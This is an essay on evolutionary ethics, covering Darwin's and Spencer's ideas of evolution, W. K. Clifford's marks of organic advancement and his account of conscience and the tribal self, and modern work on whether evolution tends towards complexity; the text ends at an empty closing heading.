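# Defining the good as organic advancement: evolutionary ethics from Clifford to Moore's open-question argument

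## Evolution and the meaning of "good": the background

Evolutionary ethics is the part of moral philosophy that uses the theory of evolution to explain, justify or criticise moral judgements. It took shape in Britain after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In *The Temptations of Evolutionary Ethics*, Farber (1994) connects its rise with a loss of confidence in religion, as many educated people no longer thought Christianity could support morality and some of them looked to science for a replacement.

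Some writers took their standard of better and worse from biology. Naturalists already placed a dog higher than a jellyfish, because a dog's body has more kinds of parts and the parts depend on one another more closely. These writers suggested that a better mind or society might differ from a worse one in much the same way. "Organic advancement" is a convenient label for views that take an increase in the organisation of a living thing, mind or society as the standard of better and worse. The mathematician W. K. Clifford worked out one version in the 1860s and 1870s, and the philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out a much longer and more famous one. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that all such definitions commit the "naturalistic fallacy", his name for the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property.

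### Which things are good, and what goodness is

Most moral argument is about which things are good or right, such as whether knowledge is worth having for its own sake or whether it was right to break a promise. Philosophers call this first-order ethics. Metaethics is about what goodness itself is and how anyone could find out. A priest and an atheist doctor may agree entirely about the value of nursing the sick, while the priest thinks its goodness consists in God's approval and the doctor thinks it consists in the relief of pain. In a passage that Farber quotes, Leslie Stephen, a Victorian man of letters who wrote his own evolutionary ethics, observed that no moralist denies that cruelty is vicious or mercy virtuous, but that moralists give "the most contradictory answers" about the essence of right and wrong.

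Ethical naturalism is the metaethical view that moral properties such as goodness are natural properties, open in principle to empirical study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), natural properties are usually understood as the kind we learn about through scientific methods. Examples include mass, being painful and having a backbone. The stock example of a naturalist theory is that goodness is pleasure. If that were true, a psychologist could find out how good a family's holiday was by finding out how much they enjoyed it. Supernaturalists hold that moral facts are facts about something like the will of God. Non-naturalists such as Moore hold that goodness is a real property of its own kind, which no science studies.

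Philosophers have never all agreed on what counts as natural. Ridge (2025), in *Moral Non-Naturalism*, remarks that there may be as much controversy over how to distinguish naturalism from non-naturalism as over which is right. A rough notion is mostly enough for evolutionary ethics, since the number of an animal's organs and the survival of a tribe are natural facts if anything is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts naturalism among the most popular views in metaethics today, perhaps the most popular.

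### Three claims an evolutionary moralist may make

Someone who says that morality "comes from evolution" may be making any of three claims. The origin claim is that evolution explains why people have their moral beliefs and feelings. The criterion claim is that some evolutionary property identifies which things are good, whatever "good" means. The definition claim is that being good is the same thing as having some evolutionary property.

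A simple evolutionary account of parental care is that parents who felt affection for their young reared more of them, the young inherited the disposition, and people in whom it is strong are ashamed to neglect a child. A person can accept this account and still think that care is good because it makes children happy, or because God commands it. The account would work just as well if care had no value. It would also cover behaviour that few people admire. Darwin noted that swallows and house-martins often leave their last brood to die in the nest when the urge to migrate comes on late in the autumn.

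One example of the criterion claim is that caring for children is good exactly when it leaves the community with a healthier and more numerous next generation. Someone could accept this and still think that parents learned their duties from scripture and not at all from instinct. They could also think that "good" means "pleasing to God", provided that thriving communities are what please God. Similarly, turning litmus red identifies acids, but is not the same thing as being an acid.

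According to the definition claim, the goodness of care is just its contribution to the life of the community. This identity might hold because of what the word "good" means, or people might discover it, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Either way, a person who accepts the definition claim can reject the origin claim and hold that most beliefs about child-rearing came from custom and are as unreliable as old beliefs about disease.

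Anyone who defines good as helping the community to survive must also accept this as a criterion of goodness, because if the two are the same thing, whatever helps the community to survive will always be good. But someone can accept the criterion without accepting the definition. A counterexample to the criterion therefore refutes both, while an argument that refutes only the definition does not show that the criterion is wrong. Darwin reported that many peoples had killed infants, especially girls, without reproach, and had thought the practice good for the tribe or at least harmless. If the practice did help some tribe to survive and was still wrong, then tribal survival is neither the criterion of goodness nor its definition. Farber's main complaint against Darwin's Victorian followers is that they passed from the origin of values to their justification without noticing the gap.

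### Two ideas of evolution

Readers in 1870 had two quite different theories of evolution to draw on. Darwin's theory was natural selection. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another. Some differences help an organism survive and breed in its environment, and those that are heritable become more common in the next generation. In *Origin of Species*, Darwin stressed that natural selection works solely by accumulating slight, successive, favourable variations, in "very short and slow steps".

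Biologists now describe the outcome in terms of fitness, an organism's expected success in leaving descendants in a given environment. The success is only "expected" because a well-equipped animal may still die in an accident such as a rockfall. It depends on the environment because thick fur that helps an animal in the Arctic is a burden in a desert. Fitness is therefore not a general measure of excellence, though the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Spencer coined and Darwin added to the *Origin* in 1869, has encouraged people to think of it as one.

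Natural selection does not inherently drive life towards higher forms. Darwin explained this in the 1861 edition of the Origin of Species, in a passage on why simple creatures still exist, which Darwin Online prints alongside its later revisions. The French naturalist Lamarck had believed that all living things have an inborn tendency towards perfection, so he had to suppose that new simple forms constantly arose from non-living matter to replace those that had advanced. Darwin did not need this assumption, because natural selection "includes no necessary and universal law of advancement or development". He argued that if an intestinal worm gained no advantage from being highly organised, selection would leave it as it was. The fossil record also suggested that some of the lowest forms had stayed much the same for an enormous time.

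Darwin nevertheless kept the idea of higher and lower organisms. He expected selection to raise the organisation of most living beings, but did not consider this a law. In another passage on Darwin Online, he admitted that naturalists had not agreed on what an advance in organisation was. He thought the best standard was that of the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who used the amount of differentiation among an animal's parts. (Clifford offered a list of six marks in 1868.) In the same passage, Darwin mentioned parasitic crustaceans whose adults are in some respects less perfect than their own larvae. Presumably the adults are well suited to their way of life, so an animal can be fit without being highly organised.

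Spencer also started from von Baer and drew far more from his work. His essay "Progress: Its Law and Cause" first appeared in April 1857, more than two years before the *Origin*, and was reprinted in *Essays*. In it he criticised the usual notions of progress, then built his argument on the growth of an embryo. At first the germ is uniform in texture and chemical composition. Then two parts of it become different, each part develops differences within itself, and the process repeats until there is an adult with all its tissues and organs. Spencer called this a change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous and declared it the law of all progress. He applied it to the formation of the solar system, the history of the Earth, government, commerce, language and art.

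In later work Spencer added that the parts also become more closely connected. Losing one unit makes little difference to an early embryo, while a grown animal cannot do without its liver. This side of the process is usually called integration, and the other, in which parts become more unlike one another, is called differentiation.

Spencer's evolution therefore has a direction, unlike Darwin's. This matters to anyone who hopes to derive a moral standard from biology. Natural selection alone supports only the judgment that a creature does well in its particular environment, whereas Spencer's law lets us rank both organisms and societies from less to more developed. But ranking them by development does not show which are better, and in 1857 Spencer was careful about this distinction. He complained that people counted as progress only those changes that increase human happiness, and he proposed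 to ask what progress is in itself, "apart from our interests". Progress in that sense is purely descriptive. A tax code grows more varied and interconnected with every revision, but nobody concludes from this alone that it is getting better. The evolutionary moralist has to supply a reason for thinking that more developed conduct is better conduct.

### Darwin's account of the moral sense

Darwin left human morality out of the *Origin*, though he had speculated about it in his notebooks decades earlier. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he wrote in them that a naturalist who viewed man like any other mammal would credit him with parental, conjugal and social instincts. He published his account of morality in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Its central proposition is that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was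 as developed, or nearly as developed, as a human's.

The argument has four steps. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and help them, though only within its own group. Second, an animal with a developed mind keeps recalling its past actions, and feels dissatisfied when it remembers that a lasting social instinct gave way to a stronger but passing urge. Third, once they have language, the members of a community can tell one another how each ought to act for the public good, and their opinion becomes a guide to conduct. Fourth, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community's opinion.

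The second step matters most, because Darwin did not think that people's social instincts are ordinarily stronger than hunger, lust or the wish for revenge. He explained remorse by how long different feelings last. Hunger goes once a man has eaten, and he can hardly recall it vividly, while his goodwill towards his companions is always there. A man who stole food therefore compares a faded impulse with one that he still feels, and is ashamed. Darwin thought the mother swallow would likewise suffer agonies of remorse if, having arrived in the south with her migratory urge spent, she could not stop picturing the young she had left behind dying of cold. Conscience, on this view, is the dissatisfaction that follows such a comparison, together with the resolve to act differently in future.

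In Darwin's account of morality, selection acts mainly through sympathy. He thought that communities with the greatest number of sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring, so he saw the competition as partly between groups. He also thought it likely that people inherit virtuous habits, an idea he shared with Spencer and that biologists have since abandoned. He had a doubt about it, because senseless customs should then be inherited too, and he had found no evidence that they were.

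None of this guarantees any particular moral code. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The bees would have a conscience, but it would differ from ours. Human conscience began narrowly, since early peoples judged actions only by their obvious effect on the tribe and saw no crime in robbing a stranger. As reason improved, Darwin expected sympathy to widen to the nation, then to all races, and finally to animals.

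Almost all of this supports the origin claim. Near the end of the chapter, though, Darwin proposed a criterion of morality, so Farber is a little too generous in writing that Darwin, in print, avoided using science to justify or challenge accepted beliefs. Darwin suggested that the test of morality should be the general good of the community rather than its general happiness. He defined the general good as the means by which the greatest possible number of individuals can grow up healthy, vigorous and with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions in which they live. He added that the test should be adopted "if found practicable" and might need limiting on account of political ethics. He also came close to defining "ought", though not "good", when he wrote that "ought" seems merely to imply awareness of a persistent instinct, so that a pointer ought to point much as a man ought to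 help his neighbour. That definition refers to a state of mind, not to survival or organisation.

Farber finds a difficulty in the criterion. Darwin ranked kindness to animals among the noblest virtues, but thought it arose incidentally as sympathy spread and owed little or nothing to success in the struggle for life. He also held that absurd customs had taken hold all over the world. If neither the kindness nor the customs exist because they helped people survive, distinguishing them requires a standard other than adaptation. Darwin did not work out what that standard was, and he did not return to the question in print.

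### W. K. Clifford

William Kingdon Clifford (1845–1879) was one of the first to take it further. He studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, became a professor at University College London in 1871, and translated Bernhard Riemann's work on curved space into English. At Cambridge he led a circle of young Darwinians; his friend Frederick Pollock later recalled that they had expected natural selection to be "the master-key of the universe" and to give them a new system of ethics. Clifford also admired Spencer, and his essays draw on both Darwin's and Spencer's ideas of evolution. In 1874, after the biologist T. H. Huxley proposed him, he became the youngest member of the Metaphysical Society, a London club where bishops, scientists and politicians debated the grounds of belief. He died of tuberculosis at thirty-three, before he could turn his essays on ethics into a system.

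Clifford gave his account of goodness as free, organic action in "Cosmic Emotion", an essay of 1877. He is best known today for a different essay, "The Ethics of Belief", which he read to the Society in 1876 and published in 1877, as Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*. That essay concerns the evidence a person needs before believing something. In its famous example, a shipowner persuades himself, against the evidence, that an unsound ship is safe. Clifford held him guilty even if the ship came home.

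## How Clifford told higher organisms from lower (1868)

Clifford was twenty-two when he spoke at the Royal Institution in London on 6 March 1868. According to MacTutor's *William Clifford*, it was his first public lecture, and he had taken his degree about a year before. Clifford's *On Some of the Conditions of Mental Development* (1868) begins with the claim that minds never stop changing. Everything a person does or feels leaves a mark, and a person's character is the sum of these marks, so character changes too, though more slowly. People tie knots in their handkerchiefs as reminders, and build schools and prisons, because they assume that such changes follow laws. Since some people are improving and others are getting worse, Clifford wanted to tell them apart, and asked, "What is that attitude of mind which is likely to change for the better?"

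Clifford compared minds with animals and plants. Nobody can tell that a cooled lump of gold was once melted, but a young tree that has been bent keeps the bend for good. Clifford thought that minds and living bodies both build their past into themselves, and he supposed that the same laws of change might govern both. He compared this supposition to guesses that had helped physicists. Fourier, for example, worked out how heat spreads along a poker by imagining heat as a fluid, and his laws hold whether or not there is any such fluid. Clifford was sure of his method but said that his results might be wholly false.

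He tested the analogy on growth, using a cube-shaped animal that feeds through its skin and needs two square inches of skin to feed each cubic inch of body. A one-inch cube has six square inches of skin and needs two, so it grows. A two-inch cube has 24 and needs 16, so it also grows. A three-inch cube has 54 and needs all 54, so growth stops. Clifford thought that a mind stops growing in the same way, when forgetting catches up with learning. But he admitted that he did not know whether anything in a mind corresponds to skin and bulk, so the likeness is only that both stop growing.

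### The six marks of improvement

Clifford then asked what "better" means, and considered what people mean when they call one organism higher than another. He found that improvement always consisted in differentiation and integration, the two sides of evolution as Spencer described it. He applied each to an organism's parts, its relation with its environment and its relation with other individuals, which gave him six marks of a higher organism.

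| | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| The organism's parts | The parts become more different from one another | The parts become more connected, so that whatever affects one affects the rest |
| The organism and its environment | The organism becomes more unlike its surroundings in weight, composition and temperature | The organism's actions correspond more closely to what happens around it |
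| The organism and other individuals | The organism becomes more of an individual | The organism becomes more social |

A polyp, for example, is little more than the sea-water it lives in, while a mammal is made of quite different materials from its surroundings and may be 70 or 80 degrees warmer.

In his lecture, Clifford also applied all six marks to the mind. He pictured a baby's consciousness as uniform until the baby's eyes follow a light, when the world divides into light and dark. More distinctions follow, and some combine, as when white, round and throwable become a ball. The child takes the ball to be something outside itself, which Clifford counted as the mind's separation from its environment. The child's ideas also come to fit the facts better, and in scientists and artists the fit becomes so quick and sure that Clifford spoke of new senses. His example of the mind's relation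 to other minds was the genius, who is unlike the people around him yet shares their wants and sorrows more fully than they share one another's. He compared the genius to the throat, which is quite different from the rest of the body but always ready to cry out when another part is hurt.

Some of these comparisons are looser than others. A mammal differs from cold air in its temperature and materials, but children who realise that a ball is outside them have learned a fact about the ball without becoming any less like it. The mark of social connection also changes its meaning. Bees are closely connected whether or not they feel goodwill, but when Clifford came to minds he included sympathy. Had he left it out, a swindler who each year drew finer distinctions, planned more coherently and understood his victims better would count as improving.

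Clifford rejected the old idea that living species form a single chain from lowest to highest, so he limited what the marks could be used to compare. He compared living species to the outermost leaves of an oak, which have grown away from the trunk and from each other in every direction and cannot be arranged in a series. Each twig still has a direction of growth at any given moment. So we may be unable to say which of two living species is higher, but we can compare a species with itself at a slightly later time and say whether it has improved or degenerated. For example, the marks might show that horses have advanced on their ancestors without showing whether a horse is higher than a crow.

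Clifford did not always respect this limit. His example of the polyp and the mammal compares two kinds of animal alive today, and near the end of the lecture he described whole Eastern nations as so "enslaved by custom" that they had almost lost the power to change. He also gave no rule for combining the marks when some rise and others fall, as when the members of a species become more social while their organs become fewer and more alike. Nor did he explain why a higher mind, in his sense, is a better one.

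### The law of spontaneous activity

Clifford considered his main task finished once he had the six marks, because people could now study which actions of an organism promote them. He then offered a partial answer, which he called mere speculation. Some changes in an organism come directly from its surroundings, while others come from its own activity, which draws on a store of force built up as it grows. He proposed a law that lasting, advantageous changes always come from the organism's own activity.

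If a steady wind bends a tree permanently, the bend becomes a handicap if the wind ever blows from the other side. But a plant that grows long hairs on its seeds for no apparent reason has gained a feature that circumstances can still shape. The hairs may later catch the wind or cling to the coats of passing animals.

Clifford argued for the law by imagining a race of animals that changed only when its surroundings changed it. Each lasting effect would fix some part that had been flexible, so the race would gradually lose its plasticity, or power to adapt to altered circumstances, until it could not change at all. The next large change in the environment would then kill it off. He also used the example of huge fossil lizards that walked on their hind legs. In his account, those that gave in to their surroundings, went on all fours and ate fish became crocodiles. Others exercised their forelegs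 violently and became birds, and the rest eventually became pterodactyls and kangaroos. Biologists still trace birds to two-legged dinosaurs, but they don't trace kangaroos to reptiles of this kind.

Clifford drew two conditions for a growing mind from the law. The mind must be creative, because learning, technical skill and critical power cannot replace making something new. He defended pure mathematics here, since physicists now needed a new branch of it to study molecules, though the Astronomer Royal had once dismissed that branch as useless. The mind must also stay plastic, and let no idea become permanent unless it leads to action. Clifford thought this even more important for nations, because convention can harden them until progress is impossible. Given this danger, he concluded, "it is not right to be proper". He had moved from biology to telling people how to behave when he used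 the word "right". He returned to the contrast between action from within and pressure from without when he wrote about freedom in 1877.

Clifford gave up most of his claim to originality in *W.K. Clifford to The Pall Mall Gazette*, a letter dated 24 June 1868. He explained that he had followed Spencer's *Principles of Biology* without realising how much of the theory was Spencer's own, and without knowing that Spencer's other works anticipated much of the lecture. He now wrote that Spencer had found only a vague notion of progress and had given the word "higher" a specific meaning. The only two points Clifford had put forward as his own were the use of the biological method on his particular question and the law of spontaneous activity. He thought even these followed so directly from Spencer's theory that Spencer should have the credit.

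### Natural selection and the simplified parasite

The same lecture contains a better explanation of lasting, advantageous change. Clifford described two South American butterflies, a sweet one that birds eat and a bitter one that they avoid. Occasionally a sweet butterfly hatches with markings like the bitter kind's. Birds leave it alone, so it has more offspring, and in time the whole sweet species has these markings. The variation arises whether or not it is useful, and the birds, as part of the environment, make it permanent without any effort by the butterflies. The same process explains the hairy seed, since hairs that help seeds travel will spread if more of those seeds grow into plants.

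Clifford could have replied that his law excluded only the *direct* action of the environment, since he classed natural selection as indirect action. On that reading the law is closer to modern biology, in which new inherited variations start inside the organism and a tree does not pass on a bend. But then "spontaneous" describes only where a variation begins. A mutation is not something the organism chooses to do, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so the law does not show whether a mind should create or merely learn. His argument about the race that hardens also fails, because it depends on his belief that a tree passes its distortions on to its seeds in some small degree, and the race loses nothing if the seedlings start out straight.

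Natural selection does not always raise the six marks either. Darwin had already pointed to parasitic crustaceans, and biologists have since studied more extreme cases. *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits* (2025) covers a group of small animals that includes free-living rotifers and species that live on or inside other animals. The parasites lost genes as their bodies became simpler. *Seison*, which lives on its host, and the thorny-headed worms, which live inside theirs, lack about 40% of a standard set of genes that biologists expect to find in any animal, a greater loss than in any other animal studied so far.

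Microsporidia, single-celled relatives of fungi that live inside other creatures' cells, have gone further. *Contrasting outcomes of genome reduction in mikrocytids and microsporidians* (2023) describes how they have lost most or all of their machinery for making ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and steal it from the host. Wadi and Reinke (2020), in *Evolution of microsporidia*, nevertheless call them an "extremely successful" group, with a wide range of hosts. Their spores have kept an elaborate tube that shoots out and can pierce a host cell. Such a creature ranks lower on two of Clifford's marks, because it has fewer working parts than its ancestors and is less independent of its surroundings, but higher on another, because it fits those surroundings very closely.

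Clifford expected some species to degenerate, so parasites do not refute his marks of a higher organism. But they show that anyone who takes a standard from biology has to choose between fitness and advance in organisation. Half a century later the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson still measured progress by differentiation and integration. In his Gifford lecture *The Concept of Evolution* he admitted that the tapeworm is as much a product of evolution as the lark, and that nothing gains value merely by having evolved. He also quoted Bertrand Russell's joke that it is the philosopher, not the protozoon, who calls the development from protozoon to philosopher an advance.

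### Is there a trend towards organisation?

Even if some lineages degenerate, life as a whole might tend towards greater organisation, as most biologists have thought. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) reports that the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea argued in 1991 that there was almost no evidence for this tendency, and that most biologists went on believing in it anyway.

Whether organisms become more complex as they evolve depends on how complexity is measured. Most studies count an organism's parts, or its kinds of parts, but *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) warns that complexity at one level, such as genes, is often a poor guide to complexity at another, such as organs. Some definitions guarantee an increase. If complexity is the amount of information that a genome carries about its environment, it must rise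 until it reaches a maximum. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) points out that this overlooks how organisms may become simpler in simple environments. Clifford's criterion, closer correspondence with the environment, has a similar fault as evidence of a trend, because better correspondence is much of what natural selection produces, in tapeworms as well as in larks.

Brandon and McShea, in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory* (2020), avoid this by separating complexity from adaptation. They define complexity as the number of kinds of parts in an organism, or how different its parts are, whether or not the differences are useful. Adaptation is a relation between an organism and its environment. Clifford's list mixes the two. Brandon and McShea's "zero-force evolutionary law" is that complexity tends to increase on average even when nothing favours it, because parts that vary independently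 become less alike, much as identical cars come to look different after years of separate accidents.

*A quantitative formulation of biology's first law* uses random walks to calculate how large this effect should be. Suppose two neighbouring vertebrae start at the same length, and each randomly becomes one unit longer or shorter every generation. The average squared difference between them grows by two units per generation, so after a hundred generations it is 200, which makes a typical gap of about 14. Some philosophers of biology dispute the law and think that complexity would stay the same without evolutionary causes. If the law is correct, parts become more different by default, so the difference is not a sign of improvement. Brandon and McShea also conclude that complexity would have risen further if selection had not worked against it fairly consistently.

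There is good evidence that the *maximum* complexity of living things has increased. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, accept this but note that biologists still argue about the cause. They measured the outlines of 944 living specimens, from bacteria to trees, and compared them with 15,389 artificial shapes. The living forms filled only about 0.04% of the range and avoided the most irregular and complex shapes. The maximum can rise without any general tendency towards complexity. The first organisms were presumably about as simple as a living thing can be, so random change could hardly have produced anything simpler, and the maximum would have risen even if most organisms stayed as they were.

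Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make a more ambitious proposal in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They measure "functional information", which depends on how rare it is for a system to do a particular job well. If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as the one in question, the functional information is −log₂ *F* bits. An RNA molecule ten units long has 1,048,576 possible sequences. If 1,024 of them do the job at least as well, the functional information is 10 bits, and if only one does, it is 20 bits. They propose a law that functional information increases whenever many arrangements of a system undergo selection for some function, and they apply it to stars and minerals as well as to life. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a 2007 simulation in which algorithms evolved to carry out computations and their functional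 information rose.

Biologists objected. Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, complained that physicists, chemists and geologists were announcing new laws of evolution while apparently unaware of the theory biologists already had. The blog Why Evolution Is True (2025), in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”*, said parasites immediately refute the idea that selection inevitably makes organisms more complex. Parasites do not quite refute the proposal by Wong and colleagues, who accept that a shrinking genome may lose some functions while its functional information for the selected function increases. When Root-Bernstein (2024) objected in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that increasing complexity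 is compatible with simple things being everywhere.

The law offers little help in ranking organisms as higher or lower. Functional information increases almost by definition, because selection for a job keeps whatever does the job better, and fewer arrangements do it better. The measure also applies only to a specified job, so a tapeworm that gets better at holding on to a gut gains functional information for that job. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most systems of interest.

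Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026), in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*, distinguish an organism's total structural complexity from the part that affects its fitness. Their model animal has five pairs of legs and three jobs: moving, gathering food and eating. Each pair has one unit of ability to divide among the jobs. How well the animal gathers depends on its best single pair, while moving and eating depend on the average across all five. Its fitness is its performance at the job it does worst. If all the legs must be alike, the highest possible fitness is one third. If the front pair can change separately and takes over the gathering, fitness can reach 5/11, or about 0.45, which is the maximum for any arrangement. Further differences among the other legs add complexity but do not increase fitness.

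In this model, a lineage can also specialise badly at first. If the four rear pairs of legs take on the gathering instead, fitness gets stuck at 5/14, or about 0.36, until more legs become free to vary. The lineage can eventually become as fit as its relatives, but only with a more differentiated body.

Complexity has not protected lineages from extinction either. Butterworth and colleagues cite the ammonoids, shelled relatives of the squid, which evolved increasingly intricate seams between the chambers of their shells. The ammonoids died out at the end of the Cretaceous, along with the large dinosaurs, while the nautiloids, with much simpler shells, survived.

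## Clifford on conscience, the tribe and conditional duty (1875)

Clifford's 1868 lecture described marks of a higher organism, and two papers of 1875 added the account of right and wrong that it lacked. These papers owe more to Darwin than to Spencer. Bivona records that "On the Scientific Basis of Morals" appeared in the *Contemporary Review*. Clifford delivered "Right and Wrong: The Scientific Ground of Their Distinction" as a lecture to the Sunday Lecture Society on 7 November, and the *Fortnightly Review* then printed it. Both are in *The Scientific Basis of Morals, and Other Essays*.

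Clifford defined ethics as the doctrine of a special pleasure or displeasure that people feel when they contemplate certain conduct, and of a special desire to do what they feel is right and avoid what they feel is wrong. The pleasure or displeasure is the moral sense, and he called the desire the moral appetite. He compared them with the sense of taste and the wish for savoury food. He thought that everybody knows these feelings and nobody can define them more exactly as feelings, though a scientist may still explain them.

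If ethics is about feelings, the simplest answer to "What is right?" is whatever pleases your moral sense. A historian might answer with what most people of some period thought right. But habit and education change moral feelings, so a person can also ask what she *ought* to feel to be right. Clifford looked for the answer in the function of the moral sense, meaning what it does for human beings and why they have kept it. He called the resulting rules maxims of "abstract or absolute right". They did not depend on any one person's feelings, and he expected them to hold for practically all human beings as they now are, though not eternally.

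### Moral rules as conditional advice

To show that morals could have a scientific basis, Clifford first defined science as the use of experience to guide action, on the assumption that nature will keep to the order people have observed so far. A metalworker may start with the advice, "If you want brass, melt your copper with this blue stone." A chemist says that brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and that the stone is zinc carbonate. Clifford thought the chemist's statement put a great deal of such advice in a portable form. So if morals have a scientific basis, moral maxims must be hypothetical (advice of the form "if you want this, do that"), come from experience, and assume that nature is uniform.

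People hear moral maxims as unconditional orders to do something because it is right, so Clifford used Kant's term for them, the categorical imperative. Darwin, in *Descent of Man*, had called "ought" a "short but imperious word". Clifford held that the full maxim is still conditional: if you want to live with other people "in this complicated way", you must deal straight and seek the truth. Someone who has no use for brass can ignore the metalworker, but Clifford thought that hardly anyone could ignore the moral maxim in the same way, for a reason that depends on his account of conscience.

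### The tribal self

Clifford started with the ordinary self, which he treated as an idea that stands for many distant pleasures and pains. He compared it to a peg on which we hang our remote desires. A man who saves for his old age, for example, seldom pictures each warm room and hot dinner that the money will buy. He saves because he thinks it is good for *him*. After a time the idea of self moves people directly, without reminding them of the pleasures it stands for.

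In a small early society, an attack on the tribe could cost a man his hut, his wife and his food. Clifford supposed that people in such societies therefore came to include the tribe in their idea of themselves. A man felt an injury to the tribe as he would feel someone treading on his foot, without working out what he stood to lose. This is the tribal self, the part of a person's mind that judges and wills on behalf of the community. Clifford insisted that it exists in each individual's mind, not in a group mind. He suspected that it was older than the individual self.

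Clifford called the disposition to put the tribal or family self above other motives "piety". Bivona points out that he delighted in redefining religious words for polemical purposes. Clifford denied that piety was altruism. Bivona connects this denial with the limits of what natural selection can produce, but Clifford's own reason was that pious people serve the community as members who have stopped thinking of themselves as separate from it, so they are not doing good to *others*.

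Clifford thought that conscience comes from judging oneself from the tribe's point of view. Members of a tribe like an act that helps the tribe, and when a man often does such things they come to like the man himself. (Clifford illustrated the difference with pets. He thought that a cat likes only your hand and your lap, whereas a dog may like you even while you thrash him.) Suppose that a man eats more than his share during a famine. Once he is full, his tribal self reasserts itself, and he dislikes on the tribe's behalf what he did as an individual. Clifford called this self-judgement conscience. If the man goes on to dislike his own character, he feels remorse. The idea that this judgement comes after the appetite is satisfied is from Darwin's account of remorse. Clifford added that the man judges himself as a fellow tribesman would.

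Communities also express their likes and dislikes. They may kill or drive out a dangerous man as they would a dangerous beast, or they may punish him to awaken his conscience and those of onlookers. They treat him as responsible only in the second case. Clifford first defined right actions as those that the tribal self likes people to approve openly. But he saw that wicked rulers could misdirect public approval, so he revised the definition to "those whose public approbation a well-instructed tribal self would like".

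### Selection between tribes

Habit and association explain how one person might acquire a tribal self, but Clifford used natural selection to explain why nearly everyone has one. He argued that competition between individuals favours qualities that help their owner, while competition between tribes favours piety. Tribes whose members approved of useful conduct survived and the others died out, and he believed the tribal self had become hereditary.

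Moral maxims therefore rest on the tribe's experience. Perhaps no individual ever discovered by trial that lying ruins a community, but communities of liars fell apart, and the descendants of the other communities feel that lying is wrong without knowing why. This is one of Clifford's two reasons why moral maxims seem unconditional. The other is how people treat anyone who rejects the condition. If a man says that he does not want to live with others in this complicated way, his neighbours tell him in the name of their people that they dislike him, where the metalworker might be indifferent. Since the man too has social ancestors, he cannot escape his conscience, and he hates himself for his treason.

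Biologists today accept that selection between groups can happen, but many think it is usually weak, because selfish members tend to outbreed generous ones within each group and migration makes groups more alike. They explain much helpful behaviour by its benefit to relatives or by the return of favours. Many models of group selection are mathematically equivalent to models of selection among relatives. Some researchers think competition between human groups has affected the spread of customs more than the spread of genes.

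Even if Clifford had the history right, his argument depends on people wanting their community to succeed in the struggle for existence, and wanting to live in a complicated society, as nearly everyone does, is not enough. A woman may want honest neighbours, working courts and a good market without caring whether her nation outlasts its rivals. She then has a reason to keep her promises, but not to promote her community's success. The pain of conscience does not show that she has such a reason either. Someone brought up to think dancing wicked may feel guilty about it all her life and still have no good reason to avoid it.

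### Uniformity and responsibility

Many of Clifford's critics believed in a will that no law governs, so they would have denied that human conduct is uniform. Clifford replied that responsibility requires uniformity. To change the shape of the hole a punch makes in paper, one must change the punch. Similarly, people praise and blame a man because his actions depend on his character, which praise and blame can alter. If his actions had no regular connection with his character, there would be no point in trying to improve him.

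Clifford still counted people as free when their actions came from their own character and outside circumstances did not control them. This is close to the idea of organic action he set out in 1877. He also answered Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge moral philosopher, who had granted that the evidence for uniformity was almost overwhelming but thought our immediate awareness of choosing freely outweighed it. Clifford did not dispute this awareness, but he argued that it could not show that a choice has no causes outside consciousness, just as a man in a completely dark room cannot see whether he is alone.

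### What makes one conscience better than another

In "Right and Wrong", Clifford asked what kind of conscience we should try to acquire, again comparing conscience with taste. The nicest food to us now is whatever we like, he argued, but we can train our palates. Since taste serves to distinguish wholesome food from unwholesome, the best taste is one that prefers wholesome food. Similarly, conscience serves to preserve the tribe, so we train it rightly when we learn to approve whatever helps the community in the struggle for existence. Clifford was willing to speak of purpose both in things people make, such as corkscrews for pulling corks, and in things natural selection adapts, such as lungs for breathing, so he could give conscience a purpose without supposing that anyone had designed it.

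Clifford concluded that there are no purely self-regarding virtues, since courage and prudence count as virtues only so far as they make someone a better citizen. He admired the utilitarians for making the community the object of moral loyalty, but he thought the end of right action was the greatest efficiency of all citizens as citizens, not the greatest happiness. He also held that no god or monarch can make an act right by willing it, and that it is wrong to keep useful falsehoods going among the poor, though he would lie to a murderer who asked the way to his victim.

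The comparison with taste works only because we already care about our health. Natural selection presumably gave people a liking for sugar because it led their ancestors to ripe fruit, but a dentist who tells a patient to eat fewer sweets does so to protect the patient's teeth, whatever the liking's original function. If biologists found that taste had evolved to fatten people before a famine, nobody would conclude that the best palate is the one that makes us fattest. Similarly, knowing the function of conscience guides only those who want what conscience achieves, so Clifford's argument still depends on the "if" of his hypothetical maxims.

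### A tribe that survives by cruelty

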